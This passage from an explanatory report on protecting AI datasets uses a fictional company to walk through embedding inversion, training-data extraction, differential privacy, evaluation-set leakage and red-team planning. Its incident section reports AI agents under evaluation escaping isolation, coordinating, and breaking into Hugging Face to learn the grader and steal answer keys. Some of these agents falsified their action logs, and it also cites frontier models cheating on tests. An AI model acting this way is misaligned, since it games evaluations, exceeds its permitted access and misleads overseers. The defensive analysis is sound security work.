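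FoxxeLabs' *2 Million Hosts Exposed* reports that TrendAI Research later found more Chroma servers on the internet, 2,500 between September and December 2025. The number may not have doubled in half a year, because a four-month search will find servers that a single survey misses. The 2,500 are servers that strangers could reach, and only a third of such servers in UpGuard's survey returned any data.

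Broader surveys find far more AI systems, but they are a poor guide to document stores because many of the services they count may have had no documents behind them. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) found 320,102 public services running language models on 15 kinds of software, often with insecure settings. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which had a basic web login.

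Individual finds show how serious these exposures can be. LeakIX's *What We Found Scanning the Internet in 2026* (2026) mentions documents about uranium mining that anyone could search. Orca Security, which sells a product for detecting such exposures, found medical records and a store of support tickets in which customers had written their passwords. Orca's researchers used some of those passwords to get into the customers' accounts on another company's platform. Orca doesn't say how many databases it examined, so its findings can't show how common such cases are. Marlpit's existing assistant has a store similar to the one containing support tickets, since it includes solved tickets.

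Turning on the login is the obvious remedy, but it has failed in several products this year:

- ThaiCERT's *Critical ChromaDB Vulnerability Could Allow Attackers to Take Over Servers* (2026) warned in May of a flaw that let attackers without a login run code on exposed Chroma servers. Developers download the Chroma package almost 14 million times a month.
- Older versions of Milvus, another vector database, had a flaw that let an attacker get around the login, according to Vulners' *CVE-2026-26190 Milvus Allows Unauthenticated Access to Restful API on Metrics Port*.
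- AnythingLLM, a program for building assistants, gave the key to its vector database to anyone who could connect to its setup page. PointGuard AI's *AnythingLLM Exposes Vector Database API Key to Unauthenticated Users* reports no confirmed misuse.

In the AnythingLLM case, the weakness was in the assistant that held the key to the database. The database's own login worked as intended, so a company that tested only its database would not have found the weakness.

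Marlpit's new vector database is not on the internet, so none of these searches would have found it, and the engineer who set it up saw no need for a login for the same reason. When the red team starts an exercise from a receptionist's computer, it can connect to the database over the office network and list all 375,000 documents, regardless of what the receptionist is allowed to read. The manager then requires a login and blocks connections from every machine except the two that run the assistant and the indexing software.

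## What embeddings and trained models reveal about their data

Marlpit's vector database kept each passage beside its embedding, so the red team could read the text directly. Some companies store only the embeddings in the database and keep the text elsewhere. A copy of such a database consists almost entirely of lists of numbers, as does a trained model's file, which an intruder may find in a model registry. An engineer who opened either file would see no names or addresses and might report that no customer data had left the company.

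There are ways to recover text from both embeddings and trained models. A red team that gains access to either should therefore record a possible exposure of the data used to create it, even if the team can't read any of that data.

### Rebuilding text from embeddings

Researchers call the recovery of text from an embedding "inversion". The attacker computes embeddings for a large amount of public text and trains a second model to reconstruct the text from them. Given a stolen embedding, this model's first attempt usually has the right subject but the wrong details. The attacker then embeds that attempt, compares the result with the stolen embedding, and uses a third model to correct the text, repeating these steps until the two embeddings are close.

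Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues introduced this method in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023). They recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly (a token is a word or a piece of one, and 32 tokens is about 24 words). Without the corrections, they recovered none exactly. They also tested doctors' notes of the same length, with patients' real names replaced by invented ones. They recovered only 26% of the notes exactly, but 89% of the full names.

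Longer texts are much harder to recover, because an embedding is the same size whether it represents ten words or three hundred. Morris and colleagues recovered 61% of texts exactly from an OpenAI model's embeddings when the texts were about 32 tokens long, but only 8% when they were about 81 tokens long. Most of the individual words were still right at the longer length.

A typical passage in Marlpit's database is several paragraphs long, so an attacker using this method would probably recover the subject and some of the words. Short entries, such as a line from the payroll file or a chat message with a password in it, are at greater risk because they are well within the length at which inversion works best.

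The method also works on newer commercial embedding models. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tested three models on texts of 60 to 80 characters, roughly a dozen words. From OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small embeddings, they recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts and 24.5% of general ones, ignoring capitalization. The health prompts were questions people might ask a chatbot, not patient records, and many began with the same few phrases, which may have made them easier to recover. On the other hand, the researchers allowed at most five rounds of correction, and an attacker could use more.

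Training the attack on the OpenAI model took about 62 hours on five graphics cards. An attacker has to train it only once for each embedding model and can then reuse it on every stolen database built with that model.

### When the attacker doesn't know the embedding model

All the inversion attacks listed in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) need either access to the embedding model or some leaked texts with their embeddings. Access to the model is often easy to get, because many companies use one that anyone can download or rent.

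Two embedding models give the same sentence quite different numbers, but they tend to arrange meanings in a similar pattern, with invoices near other invoices and complaints near other complaints. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained software that uses this pattern to translate embeddings from an unknown model into those of a known one, without access to the unknown model or matching pairs of embeddings from the two models. An attacker can then apply an inversion method made for the known model.

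For the best pairs of models, the translated embeddings revealed information from 80% of the 50 emails tested. Another language model judged the results, and the information could be very slight. For example, an email saying that an expense report was ready for approval was reconstructed as a mention of an upcoming expense statement. Reconstructions like this are enough to find out what a company is working on, but seldom enough to recover a password.

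The translation also needs a lot of stolen embeddings. It worked almost as well with 50,000 as with a million, but hardly at all with 10,000. Marlpit's 375,000 documents would be more than enough.

More recent methods make the attack easier. *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses an ordinary language model to propose the text word by word. It needs no training beforehand, but it still has to query the embedding model. On web passages it scored 38 out of 100 for matching words, against 11 for the method of Morris and colleagues. But Kim, Kang and colleagues trained the older method on only 1,000 texts, when Morris and colleagues had used millions, so the comparison applies only to attackers who can't gather much training data.

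### Pages stored as pictures

Some newer retrieval stores index a picture of each page, which preserves tables and drawings. They keep about a thousand embeddings per page, one for each small square of the picture, so the difficulty with long texts largely disappears.

Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices*, rebuilt page images from a multi-vector index and read them with text recognition. They recovered 47% of all words and 45% of those they counted as sensitive (numbers, capitalised words and acronyms). When they used a rebuilt page as a search query, the original ranked first among 19,252 pages 98.4% of the time. An attacker who already has a copy of a contract could therefore confirm that it is in the store. With a second indexing model, text recovery was poor, but the rebuilt page still retrieved the original in 70% of cases.

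Merging embeddings from different parts of the page, or storing them in random order, cut word recovery to about 8%. The random order was weak protection because another model could restore the original order, but nobody has yet undone the merging.

### Does adding noise help?

A company can add small amounts of random noise to its embeddings before storing them. Morris and colleagues found this promising in 2023, when a little noise made searches only 2% worse but ruined most reconstructions of the original text.

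That test used an attacker who ignored the noise. In *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to remove it. At the same noise level, and with texts of up to 32 tokens, they scored 0.77 out of 1 for matching words, compared with 0.87 for embeddings without noise. An attacker who trained on noisy embeddings but did not clean them scored 0.58. More noise would protect the text better, but it can also make the embeddings less useful (*TextCrafter*, 2025).

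Noise therefore does not justify letting more people read the database. Elaasar and Lopes recommend giving embeddings the same access controls and deletion rules as the text they came from. At Marlpit, the embeddings of the payroll file would then be as restricted as the file itself.

### What a model has memorised

An embedding represents one passage. A trained model learns from its whole dataset and keeps most of it only as general patterns, though it can retain some passages word for word.

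Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) distinguish memorisation from extraction in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. A model has memorised a passage if someone can reconstruct it by examining the model in any way. Extraction is the narrower case in which the model produces the passage as output.

The usual test gives the model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checks whether it continues with exactly the right words. A single attempt can be misleading because models choose their words partly at random. Researchers therefore estimate the probability p that one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is:

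```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.01, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) solves this formula for the number of attempts an attacker needs. For p = 0.001, a 95% chance of success takes about 3,000 attempts.

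Stealing a model can expose more data than using it through a chat window, partly because a thief can query the copy on a private machine without being monitored. The operator of an online assistant might notice 3,000 nearly identical questions.

Anyone who has both the model and the passage can also calculate p without making any attempts. The model assigns a probability to each token, and p is the product of these probabilities. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, p is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues count a passage of this length as extracted if p is at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. The average is rarely that high for text the model has not memorised.

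### Measurements on public models

Cooper and colleagues applied this test to 200 books and 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50, repeating this every few characters through the book.

Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter book almost entirely. Starting from only the first few words, the researchers got it to produce a nearly perfect copy of the Harry Potter book.

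These extreme cases are probably a poor guide to business records, because famous books are copied and quoted all over the web, whereas a customer's complaint about a boiler may appear in the training data only once.

Some published tests also overstate extraction. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) criticises studies that include the answer in the prompt, or that count passages so short that a model might predict them without having memorised them. If Marlpit's assistant completes "Please switch off the boiler and", this is no evidence that it has memorised a ticket. A correct gate code for a named address would be much better evidence, because the chance of guessing four digits is one in 10,000.

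### What makes memorisation more likely

Repetition in the training data is one of the strongest influences on memorisation, according to *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026). Model size and prompt length also matter. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) describes the relationship found in earlier work as log-linear, meaning each tenfold increase in one of these factors adds roughly the same amount of memorisation.

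Fine-tuning often involves several passes through a small dataset, so the model sees even a unique record repeatedly. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) tested an eight-billion-parameter model that fills gaps in a text instead of writing from left to right. Before fine-tuning, the tests extracted almost nothing from a collection of company emails. After five passes through the emails, 18% to 35% of the items extracted were correct, depending on which part of the text was missing.

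What a record contains also affects how much a model memorises it. *TRAP* (2026) compared account numbers that followed a simple rule with others that had no learnable pattern. The model learned the rule, so it could predict the first group with little memorisation. It could get the patternless numbers right only by tying each one to a person, and it did this increasingly as training continued past the point where it performed best on new examples. Gate codes and phone numbers also lack a learnable pattern, so stopping training early should help protect them.

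Results for model size are less consistent. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that larger models reproduced more personal data in total. Fine-tuning consistently increased the amount in models below 4 billion parameters, but not in models of 8 to 12 billion. The larger models already produced some of the data before fine-tuning, so they must have guessed it or seen it in earlier training. Not all of the total can therefore count as leakage from the fine-tuning set.

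An attacker may also be able to raise the rate. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how separate attacks can support each other, reports that models memorise unusual records more, and that tampering with training data can make later privacy attacks more effective. At Marlpit, the red team could change all 20,000 questions and answers in the contractor's folder. An attacker with that access could have made the finished assistant leak more to an accomplice who only asked it questions.

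### Private data hidden in a model on purpose

Models memorise training data by accident, and an attacker can't normally choose which data they memorise. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (Kim, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) showed that a compromised training tool can hide selected training samples in a model's weights while the model still works normally. Whoever made the tool can later recover the samples from a copy of the finished model, without ever having had access to the company's systems.

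The researchers hid 100 images at a time in image classifiers. They used public datasets of handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs of objects (Imagenette) and celebrities' faces (CelebA). The recovered images were almost identical to the originals, with a similarity score of 1.000 out of 1. Compressing a model or deleting 30% of its weights damaged the hidden images, but they remained recognisable. Images hidden with an older technique did not survive such changes.

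In a separate test with people who used the tool, 93.3% failed to notice the malicious code.

The study covers only small pictures, so it is unclear how well the technique would work for text. Small errors can matter more in text, since one wrong character makes a password useless, while a face is still recognisable with some of its colour missing. The researchers also assumed that the victim would run the tool unchanged and later share the model.

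Even so, the result matters for organisations that keep sensitive data in a closed environment and let only finished models out. A hospital might check that no patient files leave with a model but miss images stored inside the model. If a red team finds that it could have replaced a training tool in such an environment, it should report every model trained with that tool as a possible way for data to leave.

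### If most records never come back

For trained models, the evidence supports the objection that all this makes a small risk sound large, since nobody will ever recover most of the training records. Cooper and colleagues found little memorisation in most cases, even though they tested famous books and had the correct beginning of every passage. A thief who steals Marlpit's assistant would not have the tickets and would have to guess how they begin.

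A low average extraction rate still leaves some people's records exposed, and the risk is uneven. Models are more likely to memorise repeated or unusual records, so a customer who complains ten times or has an unusual problem is at greater risk. The risk can also grow over time, because a better extraction method found in 2028 can be used on a model stolen in 2026.

Every passage in an embedding database has at least one embedding, and an attacker can try to recover text from all of them. The attacker may recover only the subject and some of the words of a long passage, but if the database has many short entries, they could recover a large share of those exactly.

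A model's owner has the training data, so it can calculate p for each record instead of relying on published averages. Marlpit's engineers do this for all 20,000 examples in the fine-tuning set. For 64 of them, the assistant has at least a 0.1% chance of continuing the text correctly. Sixty are the standard warning about a smell of gas, which appears in hundreds of answers and is not secret. The other four are copies of a message that a landlord sent once for each of four flats, and it contains the code for the shared gate.

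The security manager therefore grades theft of the assistant as a known exposure of one customer's data and a possible exposure of other customers' data. The possible exposure stays in the report because the test detects only exact wording and would miss an address that the assistant revealed in a differently worded sentence.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is the best-known way to put a mathematical limit on what a model can reveal about any one record. It requires that training give nearly the same range of results whether or not that record is in the data. Formally, a training method M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible results:

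```
Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ
```

Here ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller value is stricter. δ (delta) is a very small allowance for cases where the main limit fails.

Suppose a model trained without a certain ticket would guess the gate code in that ticket once in 10,000 attempts. If Marlpit adds the ticket and trains with ε = 1, the model will give the correct code at most about 2.7 times in 10,000, ignoring δ. With ε = 8, the limit rises to about 30%. Real leakage may be far lower, but the guarantee at ε = 8 is too weak to be of much use.

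The guarantee covers one record at a time, but the landlord's message appears four times. At ε = 1, the factor for all four copies together is e^4, or about 55, instead of e, or about 2.7. Marlpit could avoid this by treating everything from one customer as a single record, but it would then have to add more noise for the same ε.

### What it costs in accuracy

The protection comes from limiting each record's influence and adding noise, which makes results less accurate, especially for small counts. If Marlpit published the number of questions about thermostats with ε = 1, the standard method would change the count by an average of one. That is negligible in a count of 2,000 but an error of a third in a count of three.

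Differential privacy reduces accuracy more when training a model than when publishing a count, because training adds noise at each of many small steps. The loss depends on ε, the task and the amount of data. It is usually smaller with a large dataset, where the same noise matters less. It can also be modest when a company adapts a large existing model. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* cites work showing that such models learn effectively under differential privacy.

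Adding noise to hide individual training examples reduces a model's accuracy most on rare cases, which are also the ones models are most likely to memorise. Marlpit's fine-tuning set has only three examples of a fault that can let exhaust gas into a room. With enough noise to hide any one of them, the assistant might not learn to recognise the fault at all.

Differential privacy also does not protect the fine-tuning set itself, which an intruder can still copy from the MLOps platform, and a compromised training tool could skip the step that adds the noise.

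The manager decides against it for the assistant because a missed gas fault would be worse than the small leak the engineers found. They delete the landlord's four messages and retrain the assistant. The old version, which still contains the gate code, remains in the registry and the backups until somebody removes it there too.

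## Evaluation sets and answer keys

Before the retrained assistant can go live, Marlpit's engineers test it on their evaluation set of 1,500 questions. An evaluation set may no longer work as a test once it has been stolen, whereas a stolen fine-tuning set still works for training. A model that has learned the answers can pass without having the ability the engineers want to measure, and they can't detect this from the score alone.

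Owners often keep records of earlier test runs alongside the questions, reference answers (the answer key) and grading code, and these records can also contain correct answers.

Sets for testing AI agents are more elaborate. *ExploitGym* measures how well an agent can attack software. Its 898 tasks are based on real flaws in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and Google's JavaScript engine. Each task supplies an input that triggers a known flaw, and the agent must turn it into a working attack. To prove the attack worked, the agent retrieves a "flag", a piece of data that the target system protects. *CyberGym*, a related set, has 1,507 tasks from 188 large software projects.

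### How much a leak raises the score

Suppose a model can truly solve a share a of the questions and has learned the leaked answers to a share f of them. The leak only helps with questions that the model could not already solve, which are a share 1 − a of the total:

```
measured score = a + f(1 − a)
```

With a = 0.40 and f = 0.30, the score is 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.58, so the model appears to solve 58% of the questions when it can solve only 40%.

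The formula assumes that the leaked questions are as hard as the rest. The score would stay at 0.40 if the model could already solve all the leaked questions, and would rise to 0.70 if it could solve none of them.

Evaluation questions can leak into training data without an attacker. Marlpit's engineers take many evaluation questions from the same conversation logs as the fine-tuning examples, and they now find that 20 of the 50 questions about gas safety are in both sets. Marlpit releases a version only if it gets at least 75% of those 50 right. A version that can solve 60% without help, having memorized the leaked answers, would score about 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.76 and be released. Over all 1,500 questions, the same 20 answers would raise the score by only about half a percentage point, so nobody looking at the total would notice.

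The grading code can be more useful to an attacker than the answers, because a flaw in it may let a model pass every question, including future ones, while part of the answer key helps only with the questions it covers.

### Who would want an evaluation set

A developer could use a leaked evaluation set to raise its model's score and help sell the model. If Marlpit invited bids for a replacement assistant and chose the one with the highest score, a bidder with the answer key would have an advantage.

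An attacker might be more interested in what the set leaves out. If it has no question about exhaust gas, someone with access to the labelling contractor's folder could change the answers on that subject, and the altered assistant would still pass. Safety tests at AI companies have the same weakness, because anyone who reads the questions can see which kinds of misuse the company checks for.

The AI agent taking the test may also try to get the answers. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it tested tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations, at rates of 8 to 14%. The institute considers these figures a lower bound.

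Training can strengthen the habit. In a technical report published in August 2026, OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way to access the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran ExploitGym on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it did not intend to release. It had switched off some of the safeguards that stop its public models from hacking, to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but many found a way to exchange messages and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, partly by using the malicious dataset described earlier. METR's *Brief independent investigation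 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the shared message board and about 700 joined the attack.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, reconstructs the intrusion. Its summary, reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The agents reached credentials and internal systems, but the only customer content they accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym or CyberGym. The agents also read some records of customers' searches.

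OpenAI's technical report is more specific about the evaluation material:

- Agents downloaded a private CyberGym archive of 16 megabytes, encrypted it and uploaded it in five parts to a public dataset.
- They downloaded a private CyberGym file of 731 megabytes from a user's account.
- One agent read ten protected rows of a dataset for evaluating models.
- Another copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one.

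These items probably overlap with the five datasets. The owners had marked the CyberGym files private, which kept other users out, but the agents had credentials from Hugging Face itself. The copies in public datasets created a second risk, since anyone gathering training data that week could have picked up any rows the agents had not encrypted.

Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an independent study of the public traces the agents left, reports that they also looked beyond the datasets and searched Hugging Face's workplace chat for information about their evaluation.

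### Which barriers held

Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that some of Hugging Face's controls worked, refusing 84 operations against stores of credentials and keys, but the agents still read one secret object containing 136 keys. The agents also proposed a change to a private code repository, but it was never merged. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes in the software it had shipped.

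The agents' access to the databases is less clear. Crosley, in *OpenAI's Agent Broke Into Hugging Face to Cheat a Benchmark*, writes that a network rule allowing only approved connections kept the agents out of the production database. Dubach says the agents accessed one internal database, but Hugging Face found no bulk copying. The two writers may mean different databases.

At OpenAI, an agent replaced a stored copy of a CyberGym test program with its own version, which could have let the agent pass its task. No control prevented the swap, but OpenAI found no evidence that any test ran the replacement.

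### How the first account changed

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had obtained test solutions "directly from Hugging Face's production database". Later accounts don't support that wording. Hugging Face described five datasets that appeared to be connected to the tests, and on 30 July, according to Dubach, it replaced some of its own stronger language about answer keys. OpenAI's August report lists private files and rows from datasets but doesn't establish that they contained the answers the agents needed.

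OpenAI also revised its account of events before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that agents had compromised an internal OpenAI service by early July. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem and resumed work. Within days, the agents were looking for outside systems that might hold answers.

The biggest change was in the explanation of the models' motive. The July announcement described them as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, says that most of the agents already had the correct flag, because ExploitGym's public code shows how to derive it.

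The agents kept going because some of them had read the ExploitGym paper. In the published version of the test, the right flag counts only if the agent exploited the intended flaw. The agents expected a grader to read the record of their work and disqualify them. Many also had tasks they believed were impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among them.

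An impossible task has no genuine solution to steal, so an agent given one could pass only by fooling the grader, which required knowing how the grader worked. METR found that the agents hoped to learn this from records of other ExploitGym runs at Hugging Face. It concludes that their main motive was to understand the scoring, and that stealing answer keys was secondary.

They were wrong about the grader. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had. In the formula, f was 1 for any agent that could derive the flags, and such an agent could have scored 100% with no hacking ability.

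METR based its conclusion on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI tools that they call "often-unreliable". Some activity was also missing from the data. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, still says that the agents wanted to find solutions online. Both motives were probably present among 700 agents, and some had asked for public test material as early as 8 July. But METR's explanation accounts better for the agents that kept attacking for days after they had the right flag.

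METR's transcripts show that agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Most joined anyway, though a few refused. This contradicts Fortune's (2026) report in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking".

Dubach points out that one unusual test with reduced safeguards can't show how often this will happen. Still, the test shows that an intruder may value the grading code and the records of earlier runs more than the answer key, so an owner who protects only the key has probably left the more useful material exposed.

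### Defences that depend on secrecy

Most protection for evaluation sets relies on the people and accounts with access being trustworthy. It can fail against a malicious insider or an intruder with a stolen administrator account.

| Defence | Against an insider who can read the set | Against a stolen administrator account where the set is stored |
|---|---|---|
| Private questions | Fails, though dividing the set limits the loss | Fails |
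| Grading on a separate system | Holds if the insider has no access to that system | Holds if the account has no rights there |
| Marker strings | Fail if the insider removes them | Fail if the thief removes them |
| Encrypted files | Fail if the insider has the key | Hold only if the key is kept elsewhere |
| Rotation | Limits how long the stolen questions are useful | The same, unless the thief still has access |
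| Fresh questions | Hold if the insider has no part in writing them | Hold if the writers keep them off that system |

Private questions, which the owner neither publishes nor uses in training, are the simplest defence. Dividing them among several people limits what one insider can leak. If five employees each held 300 of Marlpit's 1,500 questions, one dishonest employee could leak a fifth of the answers. A model that can solve 40% of the questions unaided would then score 52%, compared with 100% if the whole key leaked.

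Private questions also become less private with use. Anyone who tests a hosted model has to send it the questions, and the Dragos experiment with planted secrets found that an AI lab opened links from prompts it should not have kept. Tasks based on real events are partly public from the start. ExploitGym, for example, uses real software flaws, and according to Swarm traces, agents searched the web for the flaws used in their tasks.

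A marker string is a unique piece of text that the owner puts in every file of an evaluation set. Developers can then search their training data for it and remove those files. If a model can complete the string, it was probably trained on the set. Marker strings work well against accidental copying by honest developers, but a thief can easily delete the string, and someone who copies only the questions may accidentally leave it out.

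Encryption also works best against accidents. Some owners publish their sets in encrypted form with the password beside them, so that people can use the questions but web crawlers can't read them. Keeping the password secret protects against a thief who copies the files. However, the grading system has to decrypt the answers, so its administrators can usually read them too.

### Separate grading

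When grading runs on a separate system, that system receives the model's answers and returns only a score. An intruder who controls the machine running the model can see the questions but not the answer key.

If the system reports the exact number of correct answers, a person can test an answer by changing it, resubmitting and checking whether the total changes. About 1,500 submissions would be enough to learn which of Marlpit's answers were right. Limiting submissions and rounding the score make this much slower.

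The grader also needs evidence that the model could not have altered. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders see. Yet METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which the recorded action was not the one that took place. Both statements could be true if the log was intact but had received false information. All the cases METR found were small tests, and OpenAI's grader did not read the transcripts. A grader that read them would need its own record of what happened on the target machine.

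Separate machines offer little protection if one administrator account controls them all. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. An intruder with that kind of access would need to find another way into a grading system that had its own administrators.

### New questions

Rotation, which means regularly replacing some of the questions, makes stolen answers less useful. If 30% of the answers have leaked and the owner replaces half the questions at random, f falls to 0.15. The score in the earlier example then drops from 0.58 to 0.49, still above the true 0.40.

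Entirely fresh questions do more, because nobody can steal a question before someone has written it. They also help to measure a leak. If a model scores s on the old questions and a on equally difficult new ones, then:

```
f = (s − a) / (1 − a)
```

Scores of 0.58 and 0.40 give f = 0.30. With only 150 new questions, though, sampling error means the model's true ability could be anywhere from about 0.32 to 0.48, which puts f between 0.19 and 0.38. A sample of this size is enough to detect a large leak but not to measure it precisely.

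New questions are expensive and make it harder to compare this year's model with last year's. They also don't help if the grading is weak. Agents that can derive every ExploitGym flag from public code could derive the flags for new tasks the same way. The owner would have to change how it generates the flags and keep that method secret, or check how the agent got its answer.

Impossible questions can test for cheating, since a model that passes one must have cheated. But the ExploitGym case suggests using them sparingly, and only where the agent can report an impossible task without losing marks, because the agents that looked for another way to pass were the ones with apparently impossible tasks.

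Marlpit's manager moves the answer key and grading code from the shared repository to a machine with its own administrator account. The manager also replaces the access key for the AI company's service, which an engineer had left in the grading code. Two gas engineers now write 50 new safety questions for each release and enter them directly on the grading machine. They know the answers but have no access to the fine-tuning set.

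## Planning the exercise and proving access without taking the data

In two earlier exercises, Marlpit's red team reached the labelling contractor's folder and the new assistant's vector database. Neither exercise had written rules on what the team could open or copy. For the next one, the security manager decides in advance what the team should try to reach and how it may prove it got there.

### From a vague aim to a testable objective

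The manager's first draft of the objective is "find out whether hackers could get our AI data". Almost any file would count as AI data, so the team could hardly fail and would not know when it had finished.

TIBER-EU, the European Central Bank's (ECB's) framework for red team tests of financial companies, gives banks a stricter model. Under the *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), each system in the test should have at least one "flag", a goal such as breaking that system's confidentiality or integrity. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) tells testers to write down, for every scenario, which attacker they are imitating, what that attacker wants, the path they expect to take and any help they may need.

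Marlpit's new objective follows the same pattern:

| Part | What Marlpit writes |
|---|---|
| Dataset | The nightly export, about 1.8 million raw support tickets in a cloud storage bucket |
| Attacker | A criminal who wants customers' addresses in order to blackmail Marlpit |
| Start | A machine learning engineer's lost login and work files |
| Success | Within ten working days, read one ticket that the manager has planted in the export |
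| Forbidden | Displaying or copying other customers' tickets; changing any file; entering the payroll system or a supplier's machines |
| Who knows | The security manager, one director and the company's lawyer |
| Stop | On success, after ten days, on signs of a real intruder, or when the next step could do damage |

The manager had first chosen the training corpus as the dataset. But the engineers are allowed to read the corpus, so the exercise would have shown only that a permitted user can read it. They are not allowed to open the raw export, which still contains names and addresses.

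The exercise starts with a stolen login because the manager assumes somebody will eventually fall for a phishing email, and would rather spend the ten days on what happens next. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) recommends giving testers who need administrator rights new accounts, so that the company can monitor the accounts and close them afterwards. But a new account would lack the old notebooks and saved passwords that an intruder would find on a real engineer's machine. Marlpit therefore creates a new account with an engineer's permissions and, with the lawyer's approval, adds a copy of one engineer's work files.

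If the team gets stuck, the company can give it what the ECB calls a "leg-up", such as access to the next system on the path. This is sensible because the test has a time limit, while a real attacker may have months. (TIBER-EU requires at least 12 weeks of active testing.) But a result that depended on a leg-up shows only what an intruder could do from that point on, so the report has to mention the leg-up.

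Majumdar and colleagues warn against treating red teaming as a hunt for flags. A single flag encourages the team to stop at the first route it finds, when there may be several. Marlpit asks the team to spend any remaining days looking for another route.

### Who knows, and when to stop

TIBER-EU limits knowledge of a test to a small "control team" inside the company, similar to the trusted agents in the CISA exercise. The people who watch for attacks don't know about it. One practical reason for this secrecy, according to NIST, is that administrators who expect a test sometimes tighten their settings and loosen them again afterwards.

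If the exercise is kept secret from the defenders, they may call the police about an attack their own employer ordered. The ECB therefore wants the control team to have contacts at the top of the chain for reporting security incidents. The testers also give the control team a list of the internet addresses they know they will use, so that the team can distinguish them from a real attacker.

A real attack may occur during the exercise, or the testers may find traces of an old break-in. NIST advises deciding beforehand whether testing should then stop and who can restart it. In most cases, the testers only need to avoid the affected systems. The ECB lets the control team halt the whole test at any time if it fears damage.

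NIST also notes that testers can plan to stop just before the step that would cause harm. For a dataset, that step is usually copying it.

### A tester's copy is one more copy to lose

If the team proves it has access by downloading all 1.8 million tickets to a laptop, it adds a thirteenth kind of copy to the 12 on Marlpit's list. If someone then steals the laptop, the exercise will have caused a breach of the data it was meant to help protect.

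Official guidance sets conditions on how testers collect data but does not forbid it. NIST recommends encrypting the data and protecting it with a separate login. It warns that deleting files is not enough, because recovery software can restore them. Some organisations bar outside testers from accessing the data after the final report is submitted, and NIST then wants one of the organisation's own staff to check that the data is gone. The ECB expects contracts with testers to cover the destruction of data and prompt notice of any breach. Under its test plan guidance, testers should also tell the control team how they will secure data leaving the company.

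Privacy law is another reason to take as little as possible. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits the use of personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose. Network security counts as a legitimate purpose, but only for processing that is strictly necessary and proportionate. An outside firm that handles personal data for a company also needs a contract that binds it to the company's instructions. A tester who reads one ticket under such a contract has probably not caused a breach in the legal sense. Copying 1.8 million tickets would be hard to justify when one is enough to prove access. If the tester lost those copies, Marlpit would normally have to tell the regulator within 72 hours.

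NIST recommends involving lawyers in every intrusive test, partly because testers may collect personal data about employees or data that belongs to third parties.

### Five ways to prove access

| Proof | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Planted marker file: the control team puts a file with a random phrase in the store, and the testers report the phrase | The testers can read that file | Whether the real files have the same permissions |
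| Listing: the testers record file names and sizes without opening anything | What is there, and how much | Whether they could open any of it |
| File hash: a program computes a short fingerprint from a file's contents | A program under the testers' control read the whole file | Whether they could get the file out of the company |
| Synthetic copy: the testers copy a whole dataset of invented records | How fast a thief could take that much data, and whether anybody notices | Whether the real store is as open as the imitation |
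| Witnessed read: the testers open one real record while a member of the control team watches | At least one real record is within reach | Whether the others are, and whether copying in bulk would work |

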